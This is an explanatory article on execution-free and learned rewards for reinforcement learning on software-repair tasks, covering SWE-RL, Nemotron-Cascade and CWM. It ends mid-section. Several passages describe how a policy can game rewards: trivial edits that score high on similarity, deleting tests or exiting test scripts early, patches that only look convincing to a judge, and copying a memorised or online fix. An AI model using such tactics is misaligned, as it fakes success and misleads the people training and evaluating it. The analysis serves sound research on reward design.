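# Execution-free and learned rewards for reinforcement learning on software repositories

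## Patches, tests and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt with a reward, and making the behavior that led to higher rewards more likely. Developers now use it to train coding agents on real software projects. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and usually running commands, and its typical task is to fix a reported bug. The reward is most often test-based, meaning it comes from running the project's tests on the code the agent has changed.

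An execution-free reward scores code changes without running them. A simple program can measure how closely the changes resemble the fix that the project's developer wrote. A model trained on many earlier attempts can estimate whether they are correct, or a general-purpose language model can grade them according to written instructions. All of these methods reward something slightly different from passing the tests.

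### One issue, from report to score

A hypothetical Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns text such as "2h" into seconds. A user opens an issue, which is a bug report or change request, because `parse_duration("1.5h")` returns 18000 (five hours) instead of 5400. The function evidently skips the "1." and reads "5h". A developer corrects the pattern that recognises numbers, writes a test for decimal hours, and submits both as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. The maintainers then merge it. The reference patch is the fix without the test.

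A merged pull request like this contains most of what a training task needs. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes one pipeline for turning pull requests into tasks. Software splits the merged change into the fix and the tests, then restores the repository (the project's full set of files) to its state before the fix. It also builds a container, a sealed environment with the right version of everything the project depends on. A script in the container runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The script must return fail on the buggy code and pass after the developer's fix is applied. If it doesn't, another agent repairs the script.

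The agent receives the snapshot and the issue text, but not the tests. It searches for `parse_duration`, reads the function, perhaps tries a few inputs, edits a line or two and submits its proposed code changes as a patch. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their outputs, and the final patch. The policy is the model that produces the trajectory and that training will change.

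The reward then depends on two kinds of test, which OpenAI labels FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. A FAIL_TO_PASS test fails on the snapshot and passes after the developer's fix, like the check that "1.5h" gives 5400. A PASS_TO_PASS test passes both before and after the fix, like an old check that "2h" gives 7200. It catches a patch that fixes decimals but breaks whole numbers. The patch earns 1 if it passes every test of both kinds and 0 otherwise, so a good fix that breaks one obscure old behaviour gets the same reward as an empty patch.

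### SWE-bench Verified, and how to read its scores now

The same setup is also used to measure agents. SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. An agent's resolve rate on it is the share of issues for which the agent's patch passes the hidden tests. Some of those tests were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified, which became the field's standard benchmark.

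The benchmark has since lost that standing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and advised other developers to do the same. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a solver with no foreknowledge of the answers would have trouble scoring much above 84%.

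The other problem was that models knew some of the tasks in advance. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce verbatim the developer's fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue text did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

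OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Frontier scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that the laboratories still publish their benchmark scores but now add footnotes about memorisation.

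A resolve rate of 30% or 40% from a 2025 paper is therefore history, and says little about what agents can do in late 2026. What mostly survives is the comparison inside a single experiment. If one base model trained with two different rewards ends up at two different scores, both versions began with the same exposure to the answers, and the gap still tells us something about the rewards. (Not everything: training may also make a model better at using what it has memorised.)

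### Learning from a group of attempts

A single reward of 0 or 1 doesn't measure how hard the issue was. Group-relative training accounts for difficulty by having the policy attempt the same issue several times and reinforcing the attempts that score above the group's average. The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, notes that normalising rewards within the group reduces the need for a second network to predict the expected reward.

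In the usual form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and the trainer adjusts the policy so that the steps of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the steps of those with a negative one less so, more strongly the larger the number.

Say the policy tries the duration bug eight times and two patches pass. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.58.

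If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 (trainers typically add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The group then contributes nothing to the update, even if one of the patches was a single character away from correct. A group in which all eight pass also contributes nothing.

The calculation also gives rare passes more weight. When only one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a wrong patch that passes on a hard issue is reinforced more strongly than any correct patch on an easier one.

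When every attempt in a group fails, the task may be faulty rather than hard. The Qwen Team found a much larger share of faulty tasks among those its model never solved than among those it solved often. Some had instructions of only a few words or pointed to a private Slack discussion, and some had tests that expected the developer's own typing errors in the output. The team built an agent to inspect tasks and remove the faulty ones. Training on the filtered set improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Faulty tasks therefore account for part of the apparent weakness of test-based rewards, and better tasks will fix that part without a new kind of reward.

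### Why look beyond tests

Tests are scarce. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected pull requests from fairly popular Python projects (at least 500 GitHub stars) and discarded those unsuitable for training. Only 28.11% of the remaining pull requests came with tests. Someone also has to build the environment that runs the tests, which takes about seven minutes of human work per issue even with a language model's help, according to an estimate the paper cites.

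The tests must then run for every attempt. Xu and colleagues timed this for the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified on a 64-core server. The tests took an average of 50 seconds per issue, against at most one second for R4P, the team's model that judges patches by reasoning about the code. Each training step covered 64 issues with eight attempts at each, so using tests as the reward would mean 512 test runs per step. These would take about seven hours one after another, and running them in parallel would need hundreds of containers, which tend to crash under the load. The 50-second average comes from the developers' own patches. Agents' patches can take longer because agents sometimes write infinite loops, and during the same project 29 of 49 validation instances ran into the 30-minute time limit. The comparison somewhat favors R4P, which has 32 billion parameters and needs graphics processors,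 while the tests ran on ordinary processors. It is therefore better evidence about waiting time than about money.

How much the expense of tests matters depends on who is training the model. The Qwen Team, which has an automated pipeline for building environments, considers scalability the main practical advantage of tests. A laboratory with such a pipeline can tolerate the expense, and its better reasons for considering other rewards concern what a test suite measures.

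One problem is the all-or-nothing score. A reward that could take values between 0 and 1 would break the tie in a group where every patch fails. For example, scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 would give the policy a direction to update in. That direction is good only if the patch that scored 0.6 was closer to a fix than the others, which the tests can't show because all four patches failed them.

Tests are also wrong fairly often. Suppose the developer of the duration fix had put the new code in a helper called `to_seconds`, and the test imported that helper by name. A patch with correct arithmetic but no such helper would crash on import and earn 0. OpenAI calls such tests narrow and found them in 35.5% of the 138 problems it audited. In one, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions. Or suppose the pull request had also added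 support for days, so that the tests check "2d" even though the issue doesn't mention days. OpenAI calls these tests wide and found them in 18.8% of the problems. A task from the mathematics library SymPy took its description from one bug report and its tests from a pull request that fixed three. Both percentages come from problems on which a strong model kept failing, so they will be higher than in a random sample. But each such rejection harms training. In the group of eight above, a correct patch without the expected helper would get −0.58, the same as the broken patches.

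The opposite error is a wrong patch that passes. If the only new test checks "1.5h", a patch that handles only halves earns the full reward. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's human reviewers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while its agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. I would not expect the two to agree closely, since no failing test draws attention to this fault.

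 An agent can also pass without doing the work, for instance by finding the developer's fix online, and that is reward gaming.

### Three ways to score a patch without running it

Masud and colleagues sort rewards for software tasks into those that come from tools such as compilers and tests, those that compare the output with a reference, and those that come from a learned scoring function. When building a reward, it helps to divide the last group again, because a learned verifier has to be trained on labelled attempts, while an LLM judge is a general language model that needs only a prompt.

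| Reward | Needed to set it up | Needed to score one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A working environment and tests for every issue | A run of the tests on the patched code |
| Comparison with the reference patch | The developer's merged fix for every issue; no training | Both patches and a rule for comparing them |
| Learned verifier | Many attempts with correct/incorrect labels, usually from running tests | The issue and the patch, sometimes the whole trajectory |
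| LLM judge | A prompt, often with a rubric (a weighted list of written criteria); usually no training | The issue and the patch or trajectory, sometimes the reference patch too |

The easiest reward to start with compares the generated patch with the reference patch. Meta's SWE-RL introduced this method for reinforcement learning on software repositories, using plain textual similarity. This comparison works only if a developer has already fixed the issue, whereas a learned verifier or a judge can score a patch for a bug that nobody has fixed.

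"Execution-free" describes only how patches are scored. To label the training data for the R4P verifier, Xu and colleagues sampled six patches for each of 2,438 issues and ran the tests on all 14,628. A verifier trained this way can learn the tests' errors, such as when a narrow test marks a correct patch as wrong. Most agents also run code while they work, so training them still requires an environment for every repository, and execution-free scoring saves only the final test run. Xu and colleagues avoided this by building Mini-SE, an agent that can search and edit code but cannot execute it. They acknowledge that this kind of training cannot teach an agent to test its own work and fix what fails.

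When good tests are available, Masud and colleagues recommend keeping them as the primary reward for issue resolution and using the other signals to supplement them.

### Picking a patch and training on the score

A scorer can be used to select among a policy's patches or to update the policy through reinforcement learning. In best-of-k selection, a fixed policy produces k patches for one issue, the scorer ranks them, and the agent submits the top one. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each problem after training. Xu and colleagues used R4P for both selection and reinforcement learning. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, working as Mini-SE, on R4P's verdicts raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by ten percentage points to 26.2%. Using R4P to select among 16 patches from the trained agent raised the rate to 32.8%.

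A scorer that works well for selecting patches may not work well for training. For example, it might give four patches scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 when only the first is correct. These scores are perfect for selection, which keeps only the top patch. Group-relative training uses all four scores and reinforces patches that score above the mean. The mean here is 0.5, so training also reinforces the incorrect patch that scored 0.7.

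A scorer's errors compound when it is used for training. If it overrates some type of wrong patch, the policy produces more of that type in the next round, and the scorer overrates those too. When a scorer only selects among finished patches, the policy is fixed and an error results in one bad submission. R4P's weights stayed fixed while Mini-SE trained, and Xu and colleagues warn that a static reward model may diverge from true patch quality as the policy improves.

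## Scoring a patch by its textual similarity to the developer's fix

GitHub holds millions of merged fixes, each of which can serve as a reference patch. SWE-RL, published by a team at Meta in February 2025, was the first attempt to use them for reinforcement learning on a large scale. It gave a language model an issue and some source files, asked for a fix, and rewarded the model according to how closely the text of its patch matched the developer's merged patch.

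### From pull requests to training tasks

Meta's team cloned 4.6 million repositories and combined them with GitHub's public event log. For each merged pull request, they collected the linked issues, the discussion, the patch, and the changed files as they were before the patch. This gave 24 million pull requests, many useless for teaching a model to program. Bots had opened some just to raise a version number, and in others a developer had uploaded a folder of data by mistake. Filtering left about 11 million. The team also kept the repositories used in the SWE-bench benchmark out of the training data.

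The pull requests used as seeds for reinforcement learning had to meet stricter criteria. Each needed a patch that changed program code and a linked issue that described a bug. Tests weren't required, so the selection could include pull requests that a test-based reward has to discard.

In an early version, the prompt contained only the files that the developer had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was given. On a real task, most of the files that look relevant should not be edited. The team therefore had another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, list files that were relevant to each pull request but that the developer had not changed, and added those to the prompt.

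SWE-RL's policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had no tools, so it was not an agent in the sense of the previous section. It received the issue and the full text of the files in a single prompt, reasoned in writing and then answered. Training therefore needed no containers. Each training step produced 512 patches to score, from 16 attempts at each of 32 issues.

The policy wrote its answer as search/replace edits. Such an edit names a file, quotes the exact lines to find in it, and gives the lines to put in their place. For the duration bug, the search part would quote the line with the faulty number pattern and the replace part would contain a corrected line. A program can apply these edits mechanically, provided that the quoted lines really occur in the file. The reward for a response was

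$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{similarity}(\text{patch}, \text{reference patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the similarity is a number between 0 and 1. The trainer then compared the rewards within each group of 16, in the way described earlier for group-relative training.

### How the similarity is computed

The similarity comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a class in Python's standard library. According to the documentation of Python's *difflib*, the module that contains it, the matcher first looks for the longest unbroken stretch that two sequences have in common. It then does the same with whatever lies to the left of that stretch, and with whatever lies to the right, and continues until it finds no more matches. If $M$ is the number of matched elements and $T$ is the total number of elements in both sequences, the score is

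$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Identical sequences score 1 and sequences with nothing in common score 0.

The documentation compares two lines of Java, `private Thread currentThread;` and `private volatile Thread currentThread;`, which have 29 and 38 characters. The matcher finds one common block of 21 characters and another of 8, so the ratio is 2 × 29 / 67, or 0.866. This is well above 0.6, which the documentation gives as a rule of thumb for a close match. Yet a missing `volatile` can be the entire bug, because in Java the word makes one thread's change to a variable visible to the others.

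A patch's score depends heavily on which text is compared. The README of Meta's released code, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-RL* (2025), an entry in an index of open-source projects, lists three reward functions. The one Meta used in its experiments takes the original files, the developer's version of them and the model's response, and measures the similarity between the two sets of changes. In the README's toy example, the developer adds type annotations to a two-line function. A model that left the function unchanged would score 0, because an empty set of changes has nothing in common with the developer's. If the code compared whole files, the same response would score more than 0.75, because most of the text would match.

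The released function turns the model's and the developer's versions of each file into unified diffs against the original. This is the usual patch format, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign and, by default, includes three unchanged lines on either side for context. The function then compares the two diffs for each file character by character and averages the results over all the files that either patch changes. A file that only one patch changes counts as 0. A perfect one-file fix that also edits one of the extra files in the prompt therefore scores 0.5 instead of 1.0, which discourages the early model's habit of editing everything. According to the README, Meta cleaned up the code before releasing it, so it may differ in places from what the team ran internally.

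With its default settings, `SequenceMatcher` can give similar patches a very low score. When the second sequence has at least 200 elements, it ignores any element that makes up more than 1% of that sequence when searching for matches. This heuristic is reasonable for a long list of lines, but in a string of characters it excludes most of the alphabet. In a report on Python's issue tracker (2022), a user got a ratio of 0.008 for two long, similar strings. Tim Peters replied that, with the common characters ignored, the longest match was a short unique string. Most patches are longer than 200 characters, so a trainer could easily receive scores like this without any error message. Setting the `autojunk` option to `False` turns the heuristic off.

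### Why a wrong patch can score highest

Counting whole lines instead of characters makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the reference patch has ten lines. One attempt reproduces nine of them but gets the tenth wrong, perhaps by writing `<` where the developer wrote `>`, and the code still fails. It scores 2 × 9 / 20 = 0.9. Another attempt fixes the bug in six lines, four of which appear in the reference. It scores 2 × 4 / 16 = 0.5.

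Now put these two in a group with another attempt that scores 0.5 and one that breaks the format.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy with a fatal error | 0.9 | +0.93 |
| Correct fix, written differently | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Another patch with moderate overlap | 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Badly formatted response | −1 | −1.69 |

Training reinforces the broken near-copy more than twice as strongly as the correct fix. A test-based reward would have given the near-copy 0. The correct fix gets a positive advantage only because the badly formatted response lowers the average. Without that response, the average of the other three would be 0.63, and the correct fix would score below it.

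Real scores count characters and include context lines, which changes the picture somewhat. Here is how the developer's fix for the duration bug might look as a unified diff:

```diff
@@ -4,6 +4,6 @@
 
 
 def parse_duration(text):
-    match = re.search(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
+    match = re.search(r"(\d+(?:\.\d+)?)([hms])", text)
     value, unit = match.groups()
     return float(value) * SECONDS[unit]
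```

The new line accounts for 54 of the 223 characters. Any other patch that replaces the same line will reproduce the remaining three quarters automatically. Three such patches, scored with `autojunk` off, come out like this:

| What the patch does to the line | Result for "1.5h" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer's pattern but with `\,` in place of `\.` | 18000, still wrong | 0.996 |
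| Uses the pattern `([\d.]+)` | 5400, correct | 0.97 |
| Adds a space at the end of the line | 18000, still wrong | 0.97 |

The correct fix scores about the same as a patch that does nothing, and the patch with the wrong punctuation mark, a comma, scores higher than both. The differences are small, but group-relative training magnifies them by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of these three patches, the one with the comma would get an advantage of about +1.4 and the other two about −0.7 each, so training would make the correct fix less likely.

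Neither example shows how often this happens. In a typical group, many patches will change the wrong place and score far lower than any of these, so similarity usefully favors the attempts that found the right line. But the examples do show that the score is least reliable among patches that are all nearly right, and a policy will produce more such groups as it improves.

### What SWE-RL achieved in early 2025

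The trained model, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which Meta's team believed was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The score does not measure the effect of the reward alone, because although training did not execute code, the evaluation ran many tests to select patches. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches. A pipeline called Agentless Mini also had the model write tests that reproduced the bug, ran these and some of the project's existing tests on the patches, and chose which patch to submit. With 20 patches per issue instead of 500, the resolve rate was 33.6%.

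A simpler experiment is more informative about the reward. The team gave each model the files that needed changing and let it attempt one repair, with no selection afterwards.

| Model | Resolve rate with one repair |
|---|---|
| Base model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) | 5.4% |
| Supervised training | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on similarity | 34.8% |

The supervised model was trained to imitate worked solutions, including some built from pull requests. It is a fairer baseline than the base model, which scored 5.4% because only 12.2% of its responses were in the correct format. After either kind of training, about 96% of responses were in the correct format.

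Because badly formatted responses get a reward of −1, training corrects formatting first. Suppose that 2 responses in a group of 16 have the right format, roughly the base model's rate, and that their patches score 0.2 and 0.8. The poor patch gets an advantage of about +2.0 and the good one about +3.2. At this stage, training strongly reinforces almost any valid edit, whatever it does to the code.

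Meta's team also ran an ablation (a repeat of the experiment with one component changed) that helps separate the two effects. They trained the same model with a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the developer's, 0 for any other valid patch, and −1 for a format error. The average reward stayed near zero to the end of training because the policy hardly ever reproduced a developer's patch exactly. In most groups, the policy could therefore learn only from differences in format. This model still resolved 29.0% of the issues.

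On that evidence, most of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% came from learning to write valid edits. The graded similarity score added the last 5.8 percentage points, or 29 issues out of 500. That is a real gain for a signal that takes so little compute, and about the same size as the lead over the supervised model. But each reward was tested in only one training run, on one base model that was unusually bad at the format. A 2026 model that already writes valid edits would gain little from the formatting part of the reward.

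The ablation also supports the previous section's case for partial credit. Exact matches are even rarer than passed tests, but similarity scores can rank the patches in nearly every group.

Meta's team put more emphasis on another finding, that the model also improved on five kinds of task other than bug fixing, although it had trained only on bug fixes. These were writing functions, using libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics and general language understanding. The supervised model got worse on them on average. Reinforcement learning raised the score on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, from 76.2 to 79.9, but barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (86.5 to 86.8).

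The largest gain in mathematics needs the same caution as the repair results, because most of it came from better formatting. On the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 63.2 to 73.7 when answers had to follow the requested format, but only from 70.9 to 73.7 under more lenient grading. Still, training on the similarity between patches did not harm performance on other tasks, while supervised training did.

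### What the score encourages and what it misses

A policy that trains on textual similarity learns to predict what a particular developer would have typed, which is partly useful. To score well, the policy has to locate the fault within the whole files in the prompt and edit the right file in the right place. It also has to keep its changes about as large as the developer's, since every additional character adds to $T$. A test suite doesn't penalize a patch for rewriting half of the module while fixing the bug, but the patch's similarity score falls sharply.

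The rest of the similarity score depends on the developer's incidental choices, such as variable names, comments, the wording of error messages and the order of two independent statements. It also depends on any unrelated changes the developer included. If the pull request for the duration bug had also added support for days, a patch that fixed only the reported problem would lose points for leaving that out. OpenAI found much the same faults in narrow and wide tests, but a narrow test fails a correct patch outright, whereas a similarity score deducts something from nearly every correct patch.

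The size of the deduction depends on how often good fixes resemble each other, and recent evidence suggests that they often don't. *AgenticRepair* (2026) compares an agent's patches for security vulnerabilities with the reference patches in the SEC-Bench benchmark. None of the 298 submitted patches was identical to its reference. Of all the distinct changed lines in a submitted patch and its reference, an average of 12% appeared in both, which would be a score of about 0.21 on the $2M/T$ scale. This average covers all the submitted patches, including any that failed, and character-level scores with context lines would be higher. Still, only two of the 298 had more than 70% of their lines in common with the reference, so a working repair that looks like the developer's must be the exception for this agent.

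Meta's team listed as a limitation of SWE-RL that the reward compares text instead of meaning, which may keep the policy from exploring other solutions that work equally well. (They also noted that their fixed pipeline prevented the model from learning through interaction, and that the best results required a lot of sampling.) They did not measure how many correct patches the score had penalised. That would require running the tests on a sample of the training attempts and looking at the similarity scores of those that passed. Anyone with a few hundred issues with working environments can make this check before training begins.

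Textual similarity also gives high scores to patches with small fatal errors, and no choice of threshold helps. A reversed comparison or a missing `not` changes only one or two percent of the characters in a short patch, and less in a long one. For low scores, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward, found that lexical similarity below 0.5 tended to give unreliable guidance.

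### How easily a policy can game it

The usual ways of cheating on tests don't work here. The policy gains nothing by deleting a failing test or making the test script exit early, because no tests run. In SWE-RL, it also couldn't alter the scorer or the reference patch, because it only produced text, which a separate program compared with a stored diff. Special-casing the test's input doesn't help either. A patch that returns 5400 whenever the text is exactly "1.5h" would pass a weak test suite, but it looks nothing like the developer's corrected pattern.

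A policy can also score well by resembling the reference without solving the problem. The trailing-space patch in the table above is the crudest example. It scores 0.97 because most of the diff consists of the surrounding lines and the line to be replaced, all of which the policy can copy from the prompt. The policy has to find the right line to get this credit, but one that has found the bug and can't fix it can collect most of the reward with a minimal edit there. Leaving the context lines and removed lines out of the comparison would take away much of this credit, although the unchanged parts of the new line would still match.

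The formula also has a consequence for parts of a fix that are hard to predict. Counting in lines again, suppose that a patch currently scores $s$ and the policy is considering one more line, which has a probability $p$ of matching a line in the reference. Adding the line raises the expected score only if

$$p > \frac{s}{2}$$

When a patch scores 0.8, adding a line raises the expected score only if the line has more than a 40% chance of matching the developer's fix. Standard boilerplate easily meets that threshold. A check for an unusual input, with an error message in the policy's own words, probably doesn't, so the policy would score higher by leaving it out, even when the fix needs it.

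Both incentives follow from the arithmetic, but Meta's experiments did not measure how far training pushed the policy towards either. The rise in the single-repair score shows that the policy was not merely making empty edits, which would have failed the benchmark's tests. The policy may still have drifted towards overly small or incomplete patches on the issues it failed to solve.

The problem of memorised fixes is harder to dismiss. SWE-RL's training issues come from public repositories, and the merged code for many of them was probably in the base model's pretraining data. A test-based reward gives a remembered fix the same score as one the model worked out. Under textual similarity, the remembered fix earns 1.0 and the one the model worked out might earn 0.5, so training favours recall over reasoning whenever both occur in a group. Excluding SWE-bench's repositories from the training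 set partly protects the evaluation but doesn't remove this bias.

SWE-RL's exact-match ablation is indirect evidence that Llama rarely recalled the merged patches verbatim. If Llama could have reproduced many of them, the exact-match reward would have risen well above zero. Newer models may behave differently, since OpenAI found memorisation in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

The risk grows when the policy is an agent with tools. SWE-RL's model could only recall a fix from memory, but an agent with internet access, or with a repository that still contains later commits, could look up the fix and copy it for a perfect score. Anyone who trains such an agent on textual similarity first has to remove the later commits and cut off network access.

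## Comparing meaning or location instead of text

Rewards based on textual similarity give low scores to correct fixes that are written differently from the developer's, and high scores to near-copies that don't work. Methods that try to solve this problem still use the developer's patch as the reference, but compare something other than its text. Some use a language model to judge whether the policy's patch does the same job. Others check only whether the agent found the right place for the fix.

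### Replacing the text comparison with a model's verdict

The bug-repair stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's training recipe from December 2025, closely resembles SWE-RL, with a policy that has no tools and answers with search/replace edits. The team wanted to avoid running containers, which by its account had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 training issues. For a patch $y$ and a reference patch $y^*$, the reward is

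$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for malformed edits} \\ 0 & \text{for edits that change nothing} \\ 1 & \text{when } \text{lex}(y, y^*) = 1 \\ \text{sem}(y, y^*) & \text{for every other patch} \end{cases}$$

Here $\text{lex}$ is the textual (lexical) similarity, and $\text{sem}$ is a semantic score from a language model. A simple program handles the first three cases, so the model scores only valid edits that differ from the developer's.

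The semantic score comes from Kimi-Dev-72B, an open coding model. Its prompt contains the issue, the source files, the reference patch and the policy's patch, with instructions to answer YES or NO to whether the policy's patch resolves the issue. Under these instructions, the patch need not match the reference exactly. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "YES" as the next token.

NVIDIA calls this semantic similarity, but the question in the prompt is about correctness, so Kimi-Dev is acting as an LLM judge with access to the reference solution. Such a judge can in principle recognize that the pattern `([\d.]+)` fixes the duration bug and that a misplaced comma doesn't. Textual similarity ranks these two in the wrong order.

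The team compared the two scores by training the same 14-billion-parameter model with each. They also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to 0. The table gives the average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified over four runs and, in brackets, the share of issues solved in at least one run.

| Reward | With the files that need changing | With four retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% (55.8%) | 38.8% (54.4%) |
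| Lexical | 42.6% (57.0%) | 41.2% (54.0%) |
| Lexical, cut off below 0.5 | 42.8% (58.0%) | 41.6% (55.2%) |
| Semantic | 43.0% (58.6%) | 42.3% (56.4%) |
| Semantic, cut off below 0.5 | 42.9% (57.0%) | 42.1% (56.8%) |

Training on the semantic score helped slightly more than training on plain textual similarity. With retrieved files, the realistic condition, the semantic score added 3.5 percentage points and textual similarity added 2.4. Chance variation between runs could change the gap between two models by about a point, so the 1.1-point advantage is suggestive at best.

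The evidence for the cut-off is even weaker. The cut-off raised all four lexical figures by 0.2 to 1.2 points but lowered three of the four semantic ones. The team concluded that lexical scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low semantic scores still carry information. That is plausible, because a low lexical score can mean either a bad patch or a good one written differently, whereas a low probability of YES at least reflects a judgement about the code. But a correct fix with a textual similarity of 0.4 now gets a reward of 0, the same as an edit that changes nothing. The agent in *AgenticRepair* shared far less text than that with the reference on average.

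Textual similarity was also still used in choosing the training issues. DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight patches for each issue, and the issue counted as hard enough for reinforcement learning if fewer than four of them had a similarity to the reference patch above 0.5 and at least one had a similarity above zero. An issue that DeepSeek-R1 solved every time, but with code that looked unlike the reference patch, would therefore count as hard.

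The judge will still reject some correct patches. If the pull request for the duration bug had also added support for days, a judge comparing the two patches might well answer NO to one that fixed only decimal hours. It may also misjudge a fix whose effect depends on code outside the prompt, since it can't run anything or open another file. A policy could also raise its score without producing better fixes by writing patches that look convincing, with confident comments and the structure of a good repair. The judge's prompt leaves out the policy's reasoning, so only the patch itself could persuade it. The higher resolve rates suggest that such patches did not become dominant, but they don't measure how often the judge accepted a bad patch because it looked convincing.

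### From single repairs to full agents

Skills learned without tools may not carry over to an agent that has them. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a newer NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. They again trained the model on single-step repairs, this time with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and evaluated it in two ways.

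| | Agentless Mini (fixed pipeline) | OpenHands (agent with tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair training | 41.9% | 49.8% |
| After repair training | 44.3% | 50.8% |

The model gained less than half as much in the agent as in the pipeline, and a one-point gain is again close to the noise. On this evidence, single-step repair training does no harm to an agent and probably helps a little. This training also needs no containers and converged within 40 to 50 steps. NVIDIA still added a separate stage that trained the model inside OpenHands with real tests as the reward.

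Yang and colleagues also excluded every issue for which none of the 16 attempts scored above 0.5, because such issues made training less stable and less effective. The arithmetic of group-relative training suggests why. Suppose the judge gives four attempts scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. All four are almost certainly wrong, but after division by the standard deviation the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed the tests and the others had failed.

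This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that low semantic scores are informative. Setting every score below 0.5 to 0 also removes nearly all the signal from a group with no good attempts, and it did not help in the first project. Both the judge and the policy had changed since then, and whether to zero low scores may depend on either one. Such a reward is worth testing both with and without the low scores.

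### Using similarity only when the tests fail

Meta itself moved away from pure textual similarity within a year of SWE-RL. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta trained as a full agent, with a shell, editing tools and up to 128 turns per issue. Its reward puts the tests first:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all hidden tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{if a test fails and similarity} > 0.5 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

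This reward is only partly execution-free, since the tests run on every patch. But it removes the worst fault of SWE-RL's reward, because a patch that passes always gets 1 and a patch that fails always gets less, however closely either resembles the developer's.

The similarity score matters most for issues that the policy can't solve. Before training, Meta's team sampled at least 32 attempts per issue, and no attempt passed for 5,700 of the 12,600 training issues. If tests alone determine the reward, all the attempts in a failing group get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. Now suppose the reward includes similarity, and two of eight failing patches score above 0.5. Those two get a reward of 0 and the other six get −1, so the mean is −0.75. CWM's trainer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so (for attempts of equal length) the two closer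 patches get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The policy learns to edit the right region even though it can't yet fix the issue.

As the policy improves, the similarity score stops rewarding failures. If four of the eight attempts pass, two fail with high similarity and two fail with low similarity, the mean reward is 0.25. The close failures now get −0.25, so training discourages them too.

The team chose a threshold over SWE-RL's continuous score to make training more stable, since a continuous score gives some reward even to patches that barely resemble the reference. The threshold also removes any reason to polish a near-copy, because similarities of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same. Meta reports that the design helped in early ablations but attaches no numbers to the claim. It also had another remedy for the unsolved issues. At the start of training, the prompt for these issues included the hidden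 test as a hint, which raised the pass rate from 0% to about 30%, and the team removed the hints later. (SWE-RM supplements test results with a learned verifier's score instead.)

A correct patch can still earn −1, the lowest possible reward, if a narrow test rejects it and its wording differs from the developer's. Averaging over files can also discourage good habits such as adding tests. If CWM averages the way SWE-RL's released code does, a failing patch that adds its own test file can't score above 0.5, however good its edit to the faulty file.

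When the agent can't solve an issue, the easiest way to raise the reward is to make a trivial edit. The patch that only added a space to the faulty line of `parse_duration` had a similarity of 0.97, far above the threshold. It would earn 0 instead of −1, and training would reinforce it in a group where no patch passes.

### Adding a trained classifier

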